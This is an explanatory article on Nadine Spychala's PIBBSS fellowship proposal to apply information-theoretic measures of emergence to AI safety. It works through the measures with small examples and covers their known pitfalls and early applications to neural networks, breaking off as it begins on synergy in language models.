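# Nadine Spychala's proposal to use measures of emergence in AI safety

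## Spychala's fellowship project and what it produced

Emergence occurs when a whole has a property that none of its parts has by itself. A flock of starlings, for example, has a shape that moves and folds, but no single bird has that shape. The idea was informal for a long time, but more recently researchers have proposed formulas to measure emergence. Most of these come from information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In 2024 Nadine Spychala, a doctoral researcher in complex systems at the University of Sussex, asked whether these formulas could help evaluate the safety of AI systems.

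Spychala worked on this question as a part-time fellow of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a research initiative that pairs researchers from other fields with AI safety mentors. The official description of the project is one line long. In its retrospective on the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS calls the project a "preliminary investigation" of applying information-theoretic measures of emergence to AI safety evaluation. Little of the work has been written up, so "preliminary" seems accurate.

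### The fellowship and the talk

The PIBBSS fellowship is for people, typically with a PhD or close to one, who study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. Their mentors come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The third round ran from June to September 2024, with an opening retreat, a three-month residency at LISA (a shared office for AI safety work in London), regular reports and a closing symposium. PIBBSS cut the usual closing retreat for lack of money. The retrospective lists twelve fellows and marks only Spychala as part-time. It does not give her hours or the name of the project's mentor.

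The symposium took place online over four days, and anyone could register. The schedule PIBBSS (2024) announced beforehand lists Spychala's talk, "Exploring the potential of formal approaches to emergence for AI safety", as the first of the session on Thursday 12 September, at 17:00 GMT. Each speaker had 30 minutes, including questions, and a breakout room at the end of the day for further discussion.

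The talk exists as a video. A search turns up no transcript, abstract or other written version, and no paper or post restates its argument. The written record therefore doesn't show which measures Spychala favoured, which AI systems she had in mind, what danger a high or low score would indicate, or whether she ran any measure on a neural network. Other researchers have made arguments about the same measures, some of them about AI, but those arguments are not evidence of what she said in the talk.

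As of December 2026, the public output of the fellowship project comes to this:

- the talk of 12 September 2024, as a recording
- the one-line description in the PIBBSS retrospective

Spychala's software library, ComplexPy, is relevant to the project but older than it. The same is true of *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)* (Ammann, 2023), a dialogue published nine months before the talk, on which she left her only known LessWrong comment about complexity science. Searches found no later paper, forum post or thesis.

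Public response is even more limited. The retrospective drew no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. PIBBSS named "emergence measures" among the theoretical work in which the year's research "particularly excelled", but it was assessing its own programme, and Spychala is not among the six fellows whose results it singled out. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or better, but PIBBSS does not break the ratings down by project. A fuller version of the retrospective is available to funders. None of this is strong evidence for or against the project. The retrospective links only to a presentation for six of the twelve fellows, including Spychala.

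### Parts, wholes and bits

The vocabulary of the measures is easier to learn from a staircase light than from a flock. Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, one upstairs and one downstairs, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. Suppose the wiring is such that the lamp is on when the switches differ:

| Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
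| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

The micro level is the system described by its individual parts, here the position of each switch. The macro level is the same system described by summary variables computed from those parts, called macro variables. Whether the switches agree or differ is one macro variable, which the lamp displays. The number of switches that are up is another. A system usually has many possible macro variables, so somebody has to pick one or find a method for picking.

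Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives you about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all four rows of the table are equally likely, the lamp is on half the time, so a person who cannot see it is missing exactly one bit. If that person sees that the upstairs switch is up, the lamp could still be on or off with equal probability, depending on the downstairs switch, so the person has learned zero bits about the lamp. Seeing only the downstairs switch also gives zero bits. Seeing both gives one full bit, because the two positions together determine whether the lamp is on.

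That is synergy, information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. Engineers know the table as the XOR gate. Pedro Mediano, who helped devise one of the emergence measures, calls it the "perfect example of synergy" in slides that show the same values.

Redundancy is information that several parts each carry separately. If one person at the top of the stairs and another at the bottom can both see the lamp, asking either one yields the whole bit, and then asking the other yields nothing new.

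Real systems mix synergy and redundancy, and the mixture depends on the inputs as well as the wiring. If the upstairs switch is up only one time in ten, while the downstairs switch is still up half the time, the downstairs switch predicts the lamp correctly nine times in ten. By itself, it now provides about 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. The wiring is the same, but there is less synergy because people use the switches differently. Scoring a neural network this way therefore requires choosing which inputs to feed it while recording, and the score may depend on that choice.

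Measures of emergence extend this accounting over time by comparing how well a macro variable and the separate parts predict what the system does next. Definitions differ on how to make this comparison, and the differences matter a good deal.

### Two meanings of "emergence"

Most people who know the word "emergence" from AI know it in another sense. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of large language models as skills that smaller models lack, that larger models have, and that can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats a standard example, the addition of three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

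Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. A later study found that some of them become gradual improvements under a more continuous measure of success. For example, a model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about 12% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it gets the whole answer right 73% of the time. Steady improvement on digits can therefore look like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. Other researchers doubt that this explains all cases. Some writers also use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have.

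Krakauer and colleagues, who come to the subject from complexity science, think that most of this has little to do with emergence in the technical sense. They argue that a claim of emergence needs at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many fine details with a few summary quantities, and a shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do. They give the example of a fluid in a pipe. One could in principle track the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Emergence does not require a sudden change, although abrupt transitions are on their list of conditions that can accompany it, along with scaling, compression, new internal building blocks for encoding regularities, and the reuse of what was learned on one task for another. A jump in a benchmark score does not establish that anything inside the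 model has reorganised.

Krakauer and colleagues also raise a difficulty with engineered systems. Any well-designed machine ignores irrelevant microscopic detail because its designers wanted it to, and people rarely call it emergent on that basis. They therefore separate "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system draws its structure from a complex environment, as brains and economies do. Language models fall in the second group, since they draw their structure from vast amounts of text. Krakauer and colleagues argue that anyone claiming emergence in such systems has to describe both the global property and the local mechanism that produces it, rather than rely on impressive behaviour alone.

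Spychala's project concerns emergence in the complexity-science sense, as the phrase "information theoretic measures" in its description makes clear. Researchers find emergent abilities by giving the same test to models of several sizes, without needing to look inside them. They compute information-theoretic measures from recordings of how the parts of one system change, and they don't need to test any skill to do so. A high score on such a measure is therefore not a forecast that a model is about to acquire a new skill. The two might be related, but researchers would have to show that.

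### The doctoral research and ComplexPy

The fellowship grew out of Spychala's existing expertise. She writes on her personal website that her doctoral work, at the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, validates information-theoretic measures of complexity and emergence on simulated data to inform their use on real data. According to a biography at the Software Sustainability Institute, the test cases are "canonical models of complex dynamical systems", meaning well-studied mathematical models. The institute promotes better research software and made Spychala a fellow in 2023. She also works as a research software engineer at King's College London. The University of Sussex still listed her as a PhD student in June 2026.

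Simulations are the natural place to start because the researcher controls how strongly the parts of a network influence one another and how much noise they share. The researcher can vary these settings and check whether the emergence score changes as the theory implies. In a brain recording, nobody knows independently how much emergence to expect, so a surprising score could reflect the brain or a fault in the measure. Related work on integrated information (the information a whole system carries about its own future beyond what its parts carry about theirs) shows why such checks are needed. Mediano's slides summarise that field as "Many measures proposed, still no consensus."

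ComplexPy began as a tool for this research. In a March 2022 account for Open Life Science, a mentoring programme for open research projects, Spychala explained that some of the measures existed only in commercially licensed programming languages and that there was no common environment in which to compare them. Anyone else doing the same research would have to repeat the groundwork, so Spychala thought it would be better to build a shared library in Python, which is free.

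A user specifies one or more models that generate data, one or more measures, and the settings to try for each. A single command then runs every combination and returns the scores with the settings that produced them. This suits the doctoral work well, since a validation study has to map how a measure behaves across many settings.

The library has gained measures slowly. In 2022 it had one working measure of emergence. Spychala had spent about three months getting the measure's code, written in the commercial language MATLAB, to run from Python, and the reviewers all urged a proper translation into Python. The library now offers whole-parts emergence in two versions, one using standard information theory and one using a finer decomposition that separates synergy from redundancy. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure as part of a formal theory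 of causal emergence, with flocks and the brain as motivating cases. According to a speaker biography from the Network Science Institute (2025), Fernando Rosas lectures at Sussex and has had support from a PIBBSS affiliateship. Nothing on record connects Rosas with Spychala's fellowship project.

ComplexPy still depends on MATLAB. It needs MATLAB 2023 or later and Python 3.10 or 3.11, and the connecting software has to match the MATLAB version exactly. The library has no numbered release yet, so Spychala asks users to cite the specific state of the code they ran. The plans include removing the MATLAB dependence and adding further measures, such as dynamical independence, a criterion that a macro variable meets if knowing its parts doesn't help predict it once its own past is known. The models to be added are modest in size. They are eight-node networks and Kuramoto oscillators, a textbook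 model of how many separate rhythms fall into step. Ready-made loaders for empirical data are also planned but not yet available, so anyone who wanted to use ComplexPy on recordings from a neural network would have to write their own.

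## How the emergence measures are calculated

A simple example is a system of two bits, a and b, each 0 or 1. At every step both bits take new random values, but if they were equal before, they must be equal again, and if they differed, they must differ again. So 00 leads to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and 01 leads to 01 or 10. Whether the bits are equal is called their parity, which is also what the staircase lamp displays. Parity never changes in this system, although each bit on its own looks like a series of coin flips.

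Rosas and colleagues use a version of this system as their first example of causal emergence, and it is small enough that four measures can be calculated by hand. In the formulas, I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, in bits. X is the state of the whole system, X₁ and X₂ are its parts, and V is a macro variable. A prime marks a variable's value one step later. All four starting states are equally likely.

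### Whole-parts emergence

This is the only one of the four measures that ComplexPy computes so far. It takes what the macro variable tells about its own future and subtracts what each part tells about that future:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + …]

The current parity determines the next parity, so I(V; V′) is 1 bit. Neither bit a nor bit b alone gives any information about the current or next parity, so the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit.

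A positive result means that the macro variable predicts its own future in a way that the individual parts don't account for. The macro variable still contains no more information than the complete micro state, since anyone who can see both bits can work out their parity.

The user has to supply the macro variable. Rosas and colleagues tried the formula on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Small stable patterns called particles form and collide on the grid, and they used the types of particle present as their macro variable. The types at the start gave 0.99 bits of information about the types present 1,000 steps later. Subtracting the contributions of all 225 single cells left 0.58 bits.

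### Integrated information

Integrated information needs no macro variable, because it compares the whole system directly with its parts. The simplest of its several versions is:

Φ = I(X; X′) − [I(X₁; X₁′) + I(X₂; X₂′) + …]

In the parity system, the next state could be any of four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state narrows it down to two, so I(X; X′) is 1 bit. Neither of the system's two bits predicts its own next value, so the sum over the parts is zero and integrated information is 1 bit.

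Quite different systems can have the same integrated information score. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) compares the parity system with two others. In one, the second bit copies the first bit's previous value, and the first bit is random. In the other, the first bit becomes the previous parity of the pair, and the second bit is random. All three systems score 1 bit. But the copying system has no synergy, since information just moves from one part to the other, so no macro variable of that system could pass the whole-parts test. High integrated information is therefore not enough to show that a system has an emergent macro variable.

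### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, wanted to capture the impression that a flock has a life of its own. In symbols, their condition that the parts add nothing to the macro variable's own past is:

T = I(V′; past of X | past of V) = 0

The vertical bar means "given that we already know". T is the transfer entropy from the parts to the macro variable, and the macro variable passes the test if T is zero. Barnett and Seth give the example of a galaxy's total momentum, which can be predicted perfectly from its current value, so the details of individual stars don't improve the prediction. Most other ways of summarising a galaxy would fail the test.

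Parity passes because its past determines its future, so the bits can add no further information. The first bit fails in a system where it takes the value of the pair's previous parity. Its own past doesn't help predict it, but the past values of the two bits together determine it, so T is 1 bit.

Passing the test can also be uninformative. In the parity system, bit a alone is dynamically independent because nothing helps to predict it. Barnett and Seth accept this, and write that a dynamically independent variable need not predict itself well. They also note that conserved quantities, such as parity here, pass trivially. It therefore makes sense to report I(V; V′), which is 1 bit for parity and zero for bit a, alongside the test result.

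### Effective information

The other three measures can use recordings of what a system happens to do. Effective information, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses to measure causation, requires an experiment, at least in principle. The experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the mutual information between the state the experimenter set and the state that followed.

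*A primer on causal emergence* (Hoel, 2021) illustrates effective information with a light switch. If up always turns the bulb on and down always turns it off, effective information is 1 bit. If the bulb stays off 20% of the time when the switch is up, effective information falls to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions that reliably produces 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits.

Causal emergence, in Hoel's original theory, is the gain from the micro level to the macro level:

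gain = effective information of the macro level − effective information of the micro level

The parity system has four micro states, each of which leads to one of two states with equal probability. Its effective information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The macro level has two states, "equal" and "different", and each leads to itself, so the effective information there is also 1 bit. The gain is therefore zero, although Rosas and colleagues treat parity as a standard example of emergence.

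The two camps disagree about whether to observe a system or intervene on it. Rosas and colleagues object that equal weights on all states may count transitions that the system never makes. Hoel (2025) objects in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that mutual information computed from recordings depends on how varied the starting states were. For example, a bit that copies itself forever scores 1 bit if half the recordings start at 0, and zero if all of them do, even though the mechanism is the same. Both objections seem right to the extent that the two sides are measuring different things. The choice depends on whether one wants to know how a system behaves in normal use, which requires realistic inputs, or what its mechanism can do, which requires interventions.

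### How the choice of parts changes the result

Parity and bit a also describe the same two-bit system, because together they determine bit b. This description only relabels the four states, but it makes parity one of the parts.

| Measure | What it asks | Parts are a and b | Parts are parity and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-parts emergence of parity | Does parity predict itself beyond what single parts predict? | 1 bit | 0 bits |
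| Integrated information | Does the whole predict itself beyond what each part predicts of itself? | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Dynamical independence of parity | Do the parts add anything to parity's own past? | no, so it passes | no, so it passes |
| Gain in effective information | Does the macro description have more causal information? | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Whole-parts emergence and integrated information both disappear under the new labels. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, consider this a feature of the theory because an account of parts and wholes should give different results for different parts. That is convincing for a flock, where everyone agrees that the parts are birds, but when the analyst has to choose the parts, the score depends partly on that choice.

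The table also shows that "this system is emergent" is incomplete without the name of the measure. Parity scores anywhere from zero to the maximum depending on the measure, even though all the calculations are correct.

### Counting shared information more than once

Whole-parts emergence has a more practical weakness. Suppose the system also has a third bit, c, which takes a random value at the start of each run and then stays constant. Each of the three parts, (a, c), (b, c) and (c), holds a copy of it. The macro variable consists of parity and c.

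The macro variable predicts itself perfectly, which gives 2 bits. Each of the three parts provides information about c but none about parity, so the formula subtracts 1 bit for each part. Whole-parts emergence is therefore 2 − 3 = −1. Parity is as synergistic as before, but the formula has subtracted the same bit, c, three times. If a hundred parts held a copy of c, the score would be 2 − 100 = −98.

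The formula always subtracts at least as much information as the single parts provide, and it may subtract far more. A positive value is therefore sufficient for emergence but not necessary, and a negative value is inconclusive. The value also depends on the choice of macro variable. Parity alone would still score 1 bit in this system, because no single part gives any information about it.

This happens in less artificial systems as well. Rosas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten birds and used the centre of the flock as the macro variable. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled a steady centre. The centre's position predicted its own future well, but each bird's position also provided a lot of information about it, so the score was negative. When the birds avoided one another strongly, the flock fell apart and the centre became hard to predict, so the score was negative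 again. The score was positive only when avoidance was moderate. A negative score therefore does not distinguish a tight flock from one that has fallen apart.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the repeated subtraction step by step. Information that all n parts share is subtracted n times instead of once, so the first correction adds it back n − 1 times. In the three-part example this gives −1 + 2 = 1 bit, the correct value. With a hundred parts it gives −98 + 99 = 1 bit.

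Bit c is easy to correct for because every part has it. Information that only some of the parts share requires further corrections, and the number of terms grows quickly with each one. Users therefore have to balance accuracy against the amount of computation. Partial corrections leave some of the problem in place. *Invariance before structure* (2026), a study of representations in neural networks, reports that the measure is typically negative in large networks even after a correction for redundancy between pairs.

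### Separating redundancy from synergy

Integrated information has the same problem. In the example with bit c, it also comes to 2 − 3 = −1 if one counts the three parts separately. It is hard to say what a negative amount of integration would be, so some researchers have rejected the measure.

Integrated information decomposition is meant to fix this by splitting the information into kinds before adding anything up. In a system with two parts, information about the future can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic. The future state also has two parts, so the information can take the same four forms there, which gives 16 combinations. For example, information that is synergistic at first might later be unique to the first part.

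The decomposition distinguishes the three systems that scored 1 bit. In the copying system, the whole bit of information goes from unique to unique. In the system where the first bit becomes the previous parity, the information goes from synergy to unique. In the parity system, it goes from synergy to synergy, so it never appears in any single part.

It also shows where the negative scores come from. Information that is redundant both before and after counts once in the whole and once in each of the two parts, so the formula adds it once and subtracts it twice. Mediano and colleagues define a revised measure that adds this information back. They compared the two measures in a simulation of the human brain, varying how strongly the brain regions influence one another. Near the setting at which the model best matches recordings of awake people, the revised measure peaked but the original became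 sharply negative, so someone using only the original would have concluded that integration collapses there.

Standard information theory provides only 15 equations for the 16 unknowns. The user has to supply the missing one, usually by choosing a redundancy function, which is a rule for measuring how much of the information two parts provide about a target is the same. A common choice is to count all the information from the less informative part as redundant. This is easy to compute but can give odd results. Suppose the target consists of two independent coin flips and each part reveals one of them. The parts have nothing in common, yet this rule counts 1 bit as redundancy, and another 1 bit must then be counted as synergy to bring the total to 2.

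The choice of redundancy function may matter less in practice than this suggests. Mediano and colleagues computed the revised measure on 1,053 datasets with two different redundancy functions and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the results. The two functions therefore ranked the datasets similarly, but they may still give a particular system different scores. The finer of ComplexPy's two versions of whole-parts emergence relies on this kind of decomposition, so it also requires choosing a redundancy function.

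### Aaronson's objection to Hoel

Another criticism of Hoel's theory is that its central comparison may be unfair. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson works through an example with eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If the experimenter sets each state equally often, the system ends up in state 1 seven times out of eight, and effective information is about 0.54 bits. Aaronson then groups states 1 to 7 into macro state A and calls state 8 macro state B. Each macro state leads to itself, so if A and B are set equally often, effective information is 1 bit, apparently almost half a bit more than at the micro level.

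Aaronson calls this "a normalization issue". Equal weights on the eight micro states would give A a weight of 7/8 and B a weight of 1/8, but Hoel's calculation gives each of them 1/2. If the macro weights have to follow from the micro weights, the macro level also scores 0.54 bits, so it gains nothing over the micro level. A standard theorem guarantees that, under this condition, a summary of the full state never predicts more than the full state does. Aaronson doesn't object to explaining air travel by economics rather than by quarks, but he doesn't think the mathematics shows that the macro level contains anything the micro level lacks.

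Hoel replies that each level needs its own experiment. A medical trial assigns patients to treatments with equal probability, without weighting the treatments by how many molecular arrangements would count as each. Under Aaronson's rule, an experimenter would have to count the atoms in each position of a light switch to measure how strongly the switch affects the bulb. Hoel also compares macro states to error-correcting codes, which send more information through a noisy channel by making better use of its inputs.

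This is a good description of how people run experiments, but it does not answer Aaronson's point. In the example, the macro experiment puts the system in state 8 half of the time, while the micro experiment does so only one time in eight. A micro experiment that also put the system in state 8 half of the time would yield the full 1 bit. Hoel would say that such an experiment treats the micro level as if it were the macro level. That may be so, but then the gain comes from the choice of interventions, and someone who knows the full micro state can predict what happens next at least as well as someone who knows only the macro state.

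A stronger criticism, according to Hoel, is that nobody has proved effective information to be the uniquely right measure of causation. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) respond by testing more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields. All of them showed causal emergence in some cases, so the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to effective information. *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, still objects to the comparison between levels. It traces the problems to the theory's averaging steps and its equal weighting of states, and argues that interventions on Hoel's macro variables are ambiguous.

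### Causal Emergence 2.0

In 2025 Hoel published a new version of the theory. In *Now published*, an essay for general readers, he concedes that the original mathematics had "holes and flaws" and that effective information in particular had left some people unconvinced.

The change is easiest to see from a formula that splits effective information into three quantities:

effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

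Determinism is how reliably each state leads to one particular next state, and degeneracy is how much different states lead to the same next states. Both run from 0 to 1. The earlier version of the measure multiplies the difference, determinism minus degeneracy, by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Going to the macro level often increases the difference but reduces n, and the two effects can cancel out. The new version drops the factor log₂ n and uses only the difference.

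For the parity system, this raises the gain from zero to 0.5. The micro level has a determinism of 0.5 and no degeneracy, so it scores 0.5. The macro level has a determinism of 1, so it scores 1. Hoel makes the same point with a system of eight states in two blocks of four, which stays in its block but moves at random inside it. Its gain is zero under the old measure and large under the new one.

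Hoel still recommends giving all states equal weight at each level, but argues that the new theory no longer depends on it. Aaronson's example supports this, because the new score is still higher at the macro level (about 0.54) than at the micro level (about 0.18) with the weights that Aaronson asks for. But both levels carry the same amount of information, 0.54 bits. The scores differ because the new measure in effect divides that amount by the maximum possible for each level, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two. The higher score therefore shows that the macro description uses more of its capacity, and Aaronson's claim about prediction still stands.

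In the new theory, the calculation also covers more than one macro level. It starts from the micro states, merges them step by step, and records how much each step adds to the score. A system's "emergent complexity" is high when many steps contribute and low when a single level dominates. Jansma and Hoel (2025) argue in *Engineering Emergence* that even many simple systems have several contributing levels, though these are a small subset of all the possible ones. Finding them takes a lot of computation, because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the number grows so fast that Hoel relies on shortcuts for large systems.

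## Applying the measures to neural networks

The parity system has two obvious parts, a clear time step and an obvious macro variable, and its rules fix every probability exactly. To measure a neural network, an analyst has to choose the parts, the time step and the macro variable, and then estimate the probabilities from a limited recording. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that these three choices are "not given by the theory".

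Several groups have made these choices and measured real networks. Their results are not outputs of Spychala's fellowship.

### Small networks in 2020

In the simplest kind of neural network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, measured effective information with layers in place of time steps. They assigned new random values to all the neurons in a layer 10 million times and recorded how the next layer responded.

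Marrow and colleagues trained two tiny networks, three times each. One sorted iris flowers into three species and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other recognised handwritten digits and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5. To keep the calculation feasible, they shrank the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4.

Effective information changed most while the network's error was falling fastest. It stayed mostly flat during overfitting, when a network's results on its training examples no longer carry over to new ones. The researchers compared the curves qualitatively and did not run a statistical test. When they added unnecessary layers to the digit network, it learned just as well, and the extra layers changed little during training.

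Marrow and colleagues also calculated a version of integrated information, by taking the information a whole layer transmits and subtracting what each of its neurons transmits to each neuron in the next layer. It was higher in the digit network, and they attribute this to the harder task. The digit network also had more neurons, which could also explain the difference.

The study did not group neurons into macro variables, so it did not test whether a macro level has more effective information than the neurons. Hoel suggested in 2025 that Causal Emergence 2.0 could analyse deep networks at several scales, but he did not test this experimentally.

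### What counts as a part

Modern language models have far too many neurons for this method, so researchers usually choose larger parts. One option is the attention head, a unit that passes information from relevant earlier words to the current one. In some models, the parts can also be experts, sub-networks of which only a few are used at a time. In a group of AI agents, each agent can be a part.

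Superposition is another difficulty, besides size. A network can represent more features, such as "this text is in French", than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and letting the features overlap. Two neurons might then carry information jointly just because one feature is spread over both. If the analyst took features as the parts instead of neurons, a single part would carry the same information and the synergy would disappear, much as relabelling the parity system removed its emergence.

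But features are not cleanly separate either. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a study from Pedro Mediano's group at Imperial College London, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of text. They found that overlap between features, which earlier work had mostly treated as noise for the network to filter out, can be useful when the features are correlated. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the signal for one helps to reconstruct the other. When the network compressed the 10,000 words into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when training penalised large weights.

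Correlated features share information, so using them as parts again subtracts that information more than once, which can make whole-parts emergence negative. Prieto and colleagues studied the geometry of features but did not calculate synergy, so their work doesn't show how much information the features carry jointly. Matteo Neri, a PhD student, is working with Mediano's team on how redundant and synergistic information is distributed in superposition.

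One experiment with features as parts found almost no synergy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a model of biological cells by switching off features in threes and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the three separate effects. The joint effect was larger than the sum in 7 of 5,000 cases and smaller in 4,703. The experiment measured synergy between interventions, which differs from synergy in information theory, so the result does not directly contradict studies that find synergy between attention heads.

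### What counts as time

The measures compare a system's present with its future, but a network that classifies an image passes numbers from layer to layer and stops. Treating layers as time steps works for effective information but is awkward for integrated information, which requires each part to have a next value of its own. When five neurons feed into three, no neuron in the second layer holds the next value of a particular neuron in the first.

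Language models have a more natural time step, because they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An analyst can record the activity of every attention head at each token and treat the result like a brain recording. However, a head can use information from any earlier token, so the activity at one token is not the complete state of the system. The heads also respond to the same text, so if they all become more active at the start of a sentence, their recordings will share information even if none affects the others.

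Researchers usually track changes during training by repeating the whole measurement at several points and comparing the scores. They could instead treat each training step as a time step, but they would then have to predict the network's next weights from its current ones, with only one sequence of weights per training run to learn from. For groups of agents, the obvious time step is a turn of the conversation or a round of a game, though this can also leave few observations.

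The result also depends on how many steps ahead the measure looks. Suppose a variable starts with two independent random bits and then always repeats its value from two tokens earlier. Its present value gives no information about its value one token later, but one bit about its value two tokens later. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend reporting results for at least one alternative timescale.

### Which macro variable to test

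Sometimes the task suggests a macro variable, such as the total error of a group of agents. Otherwise the analyst can use a statistical summary, such as the weighted sum of the parts that varies most. A low score applies only to the chosen variable, and another might have scored higher.

Checking every possible macro variable is impossible, as it is with Hoel's groupings of states. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states, which allow 2 to the power of 1,024 macro variables even if each variable can take only two values.

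Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to do the searching. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the Neural Information Squeezer, which learns macro variables from data, and a successor that directly maximises effective information. They report that the successor found emergent macro variables in simulated data and brain recordings. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) calculates effective information for such a network by treating each output as the centre of a bell curve whose width depends on the network's prediction error. Riedl and Rosas write that whole-parts emergence can also serve as the training objective.

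A flexible search can find a variable that predicts itself in one recording only by luck, so it's important to test the result on new data. Even a real result may be uninteresting. For example, the language a response is written in rarely changes from one token to the next, so it predicts itself very well.

Many studies avoid choosing a macro variable by measuring synergy between pairs of parts. These measurements can show that the parts jointly carry information, but they do not identify a macro variable that carries it.

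### Estimating information from limited data

Suppose the parts of a system are fair coins, all tossed afresh at every step. The present tells nothing about the future, so the true mutual information is zero. An analyst who doesn't know this records 1,000 steps, counts how often each combination occurs, and puts the frequencies into the formula. On average, the result is roughly this:

| Number of coins | Combinations of present and next state | Estimated information |
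|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0007 bits |
| 3 | 64 | 0.04 bits |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.8 bits |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 8.3 bits |

With ten coins, nearly all of the 1,000 observations are combinations that occur only once, so each present state seems to predict the next one almost perfectly. The estimates for single coins remain close to zero, so subtracting them barely lowers the result. Integrated information comes out at about 8.3 bits, even though the coins are independent.

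Shuffling the steps of the recording and repeating the calculation would reveal the error, because the shuffled data would also give about 8.3 bits. Riedl and Rosas recommend such comparisons, and they advise shuffling whole blocks when neighbouring steps resemble each other.

Neurons are harder to measure than coins because their values are continuous. In principle, a network without noise can transmit infinite information, since its exact output may reveal unlimited digits of its input. Marrow and colleagues avoided this by sorting each neuron's values into bins. With eight bins, six neurons have 262,144 joint states, and 30 neurons have about 10²⁷. The 10 million noise samples were enough for the estimates to settle in layers of up to six neurons. The number of bins changes the size of the score, but the researchers found that the score still rose and fell in the same way as the strength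 of a connection changed.

This problem is much smaller for whole-parts emergence if the macro variable is simple, because each term in the formula involves only two variables. By contrast, Riedl and Rosas consider a full decomposition into redundant, unique and synergistic information intractable for six or more variables. Analysts of large networks tend to study pairs instead. A thousand attention heads form 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but about 166 million triplets.

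Analysing variables only in pairs can miss much of the synergy in larger sets. If a target is the parity of three random bits, any two of them give no information about it, so a pairwise analysis finds zero synergy, although the three together have one bit. Such misses may be common, since *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) concludes that synergy becomes much more prominent as sets of variables get larger. It also warns about the O-information, a summary that takes less computation for large sets but gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. A shift towards synergy on that measure can mean that synergy rose or that redundancy fell.

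### The 2026 estimators for large systems

In January 2026, Sas and colleagues published corrections that deal with the repeated subtraction of shared information but not with the shortage of data. They tested the corrections on ten simulated birds, with 20 runs for each setting, and on six recordings of ten fish in a tank. The macro variable was always the centre of the group.

| System | Original score | After the first correction |
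|---|---|---|
| Birds, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Birds, moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds, strong avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction turned a negative score for the tightest flock into a positive one and revealed emergence in the fish where the original measure had found none. When the researchers applied all the corrections, the tightest flock scored higher than the moderate one. The earlier peak at moderate avoidance, which had fitted the idea that emergence lies between order and disorder, seems to have come largely from the repeated subtraction. Sas and colleagues want to see more settings and other kinds of movement before drawing a firm conclusion.

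They did not test a neural network, which could be a much harder case. The simulated birds all follow the same rules, and nearly all the information they share is common to the whole flock. The first correction restores this kind of information. Attention heads are more varied. In the earlier example with a hundred copies of bit c, the first correction was enough. If one of the hundred parts lacked the copy, no information would be common to all of them, and the first correction would leave the score at −97.

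The second correction would fix that case, but ten such parts would require the eleventh correction, which involves about 17 trillion groups of parts. Leaving out uninformative heads beforehand would help, though the analyst would have to justify the selection.

### Synergy inside language models

The most extensive study of language models so far is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, including Mediano and Rosas. They treated attention heads as the parts in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts as the parts in DeepSeek V2 Lite.

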